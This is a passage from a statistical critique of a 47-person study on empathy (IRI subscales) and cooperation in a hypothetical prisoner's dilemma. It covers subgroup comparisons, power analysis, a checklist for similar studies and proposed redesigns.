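A better analysis would compare everyone who has a given label with everyone who does not. The next table makes this comparison for the labels in the main table, counting full cooperation as 100%, partial cooperation as 50% and defection as 0%.

| Subscale | People with the label | Cooperation with the label | Cooperation without it | Difference in points (95% interval) |
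|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective taking | 30 | 58.3% | 58.8% | −0.5 (−23 to 22) |
| Empathic concern | 20 | 57.5% | 59.3% | −1.8 (−24 to 20) |
| Fantasy | 19 | 60.5% | 57.1% | 3.4 (−19 to 26) |
| Personal distress | 13 | 42.3% | 64.7% | −22.4 (−46 to 1) |

The three subscales that supposedly matter make almost no difference. The pure cases of perspective taking cooperated 72% of the time, but selecting them hid the other 21 people with that label, who cooperated only 52% of the time.

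The difference for personal distress is larger, with a p-value of about 0.06. Under Holm's method, the smallest of four p-values has to be below 0.0125, so this difference can at most suggest a hypothesis for another study. All four comparisons depend on labels that are probably wrong for some people. The published data show no sign of a strong link between empathy and cooperation, but these comparisons are not good estimates of how the two are related.

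### What 47 people could have shown

Suppose the researchers had scored the IRI correctly and correlated empathic concern with cooperation across all 47 people. If the true correlation were 0.08, the study would have had about an 8% chance of a significant result. Only correlations beyond about 0.29 in either direction would have been significant, so any significant positive correlation would have been more than three times the true value. About one significant result in 13 would have been negative.

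If the observed correlation had been exactly 0.08, the 95% interval would have run from −0.21 to 0.36. That range includes a moderate negative correlation, no correlation, and a correlation stronger than the one between social value orientation and cooperation. Even social value orientation, the best predictor in the meta-analysis, would have reached significance in only about half of studies this size.

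A sample of 47 gives 80% power only if the true correlation is about 0.40. With a yes-or-no choice, that means roughly 67% of the more empathic half cooperate and 33% of the less empathic half do. A sample this size can therefore rule out very strong links, since a correct analysis would almost certainly have found a true correlation of 0.63.

*In Others' Shoes* (Artinger, Exadaktylos and colleagues, 2014) tested 120 German students, who sat in separate cubicles and earned an average of €14. The study measured empathy with a four-item empathic concern scale, which had an alpha of .80, and with photographs. Half of the students took the empathy tests before playing and half took them afterwards, and the order made no difference. Neither measure predicted offers in a dictator game or an ultimatum game.

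Artinger and colleagues concluded that individual differences in empathy do not shape social preferences. That conclusion is too strong for a main analysis of 103 people. A sample of that size has only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a correlation of 0.15, the meta-analysis's estimate for dictator games. The data are sound and belong in a meta-analysis, but they can't establish that there is no link.

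### What survives

The prison study does show that many people choose to cooperate in a hypothetical dilemma. Seventeen of the 47 participants cooperated fully (36%, with an interval from 24% to 50%), and another 21 did so partly. This fits the results of games played for money, but it is weaker evidence because participants gave up nothing by cooperating.

The 21 partial cooperators have 42 recorded answers, and 33 of these were for outcomes in which both players made the same choice. Many of these people may have meant that they would cooperate with a cooperator and defect against a defector. The payoff model predicts this for anyone whose λ lies between its two thresholds, about 0.05 and 0.67. A sense of fairness would lead to the same answers.

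The algebra behind those thresholds is correct. Elsewhere, the paper's general definition of a prisoner's dilemma wrongly ranks mutual defection above exploiting a cooperator, but the payoffs in the game itself are in the right order. *Empathy in Bimatrix Games* (Powers, Smyrnakis and Tembine, 2017) later applied an empathetic payoff model to one-shot two-player games more generally.

However, Rossi and colleagues never estimated anyone's λ or connected it to the IRI. They argue that the model captures players' preferences better than the classical one because it allows cooperation, but it would allow any amount of cooperation. The model fits the results perfectly if 17 people have a λ above 0.67, 21 are between the thresholds and 9 are below 0.05, but other values would fit the opposite results just as well. To test the model, researchers would have to measure λ in one task and use it to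 predict choices in another.

### A checklist for similar studies

1. Count the people in each analysis. Answers, imaginary partners and answer categories are not extra participants.
2. Add up the tables. Each person should have as many answers as there are items, and group sizes should agree throughout the paper.
3. Compare the average questionnaire scores with published ones. A large gap may mean that someone forgot to reverse items.
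4. Check whether cooperating cost the participants anything and benefited a real person.
5. Look for a plan written before the data came in that names the subscale, any cut-offs and the main test. Look also for measures that disappear. Rossi and colleagues mention recording reaction times and closeness to the other player but report no results for either.
6. Recalculate the p-value from the correlation and the number of people.
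7. Ask for a plot with one point per person. Makin and Orban de Xivry show that a single extreme point can create a correlation between unrelated variables.
8. Compare the estimate with those from larger studies. In Makin and Orban de Xivry's simulations with 15 people and no true correlation, the false positives were roughly 0.5 to 0.75, so a large correlation in a tiny sample is no reassurance.
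9. Read the confidence interval before the conclusion, and ask which plausible correlations it rules out.
10. Be wary of words such as "effect" and "influence" if nobody was randomly assigned to anything.

### Repairing the 47-person design

The easiest fix is to rescore the original questionnaires, if they still exist. The team could reverse-score the items that require it, correlate empathic concern with cooperation across all 47 people, and publish the correlation with its confidence interval. The estimate would be very imprecise, and it would not qualify for a meta-analysis like Thielmann and colleagues' because the partner was imaginary.

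A new study with 47 people could follow the specimen protocol for about £400. This would fix the measurement problems, but statistical power would still be too low. Even if each person played four different social dilemmas and the researchers averaged the choices, the chance of detecting the link between empathy and cooperation would rise only to about 11%.

A study this small is still worth running as a pilot or as part of a larger project. If 34 laboratories each tested 47 people with the same materials, together they would have the 1,600 participants needed to detect the observed correlation of 0.07.

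A single laboratory limited to 47 people would do better to study situational empathy. Each participant could play the graded pound game with two real partners, after reading a note from one about a recent misfortune and a note from the other about an ordinary week. The researchers would randomise the order and pay for one of the two choices. Comparing each person's two choices removes stable differences between people, which make up most of the variation. If the two choices correlate at 0.75, 47 people could detect a difference of about 0.3 standard deviations with 80% power, whereas an experiment with separate groups would need about 175 people per group.

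Seeing both notes would make the experiment's purpose easier to guess, so the researchers should also check with a separate group whether people guess it. The experiment would test whether learning of someone's trouble makes people more generous to them, and with 47 participants it would have a reasonable chance of answering that question. It could not show whether people with high IRI scores cooperate more.
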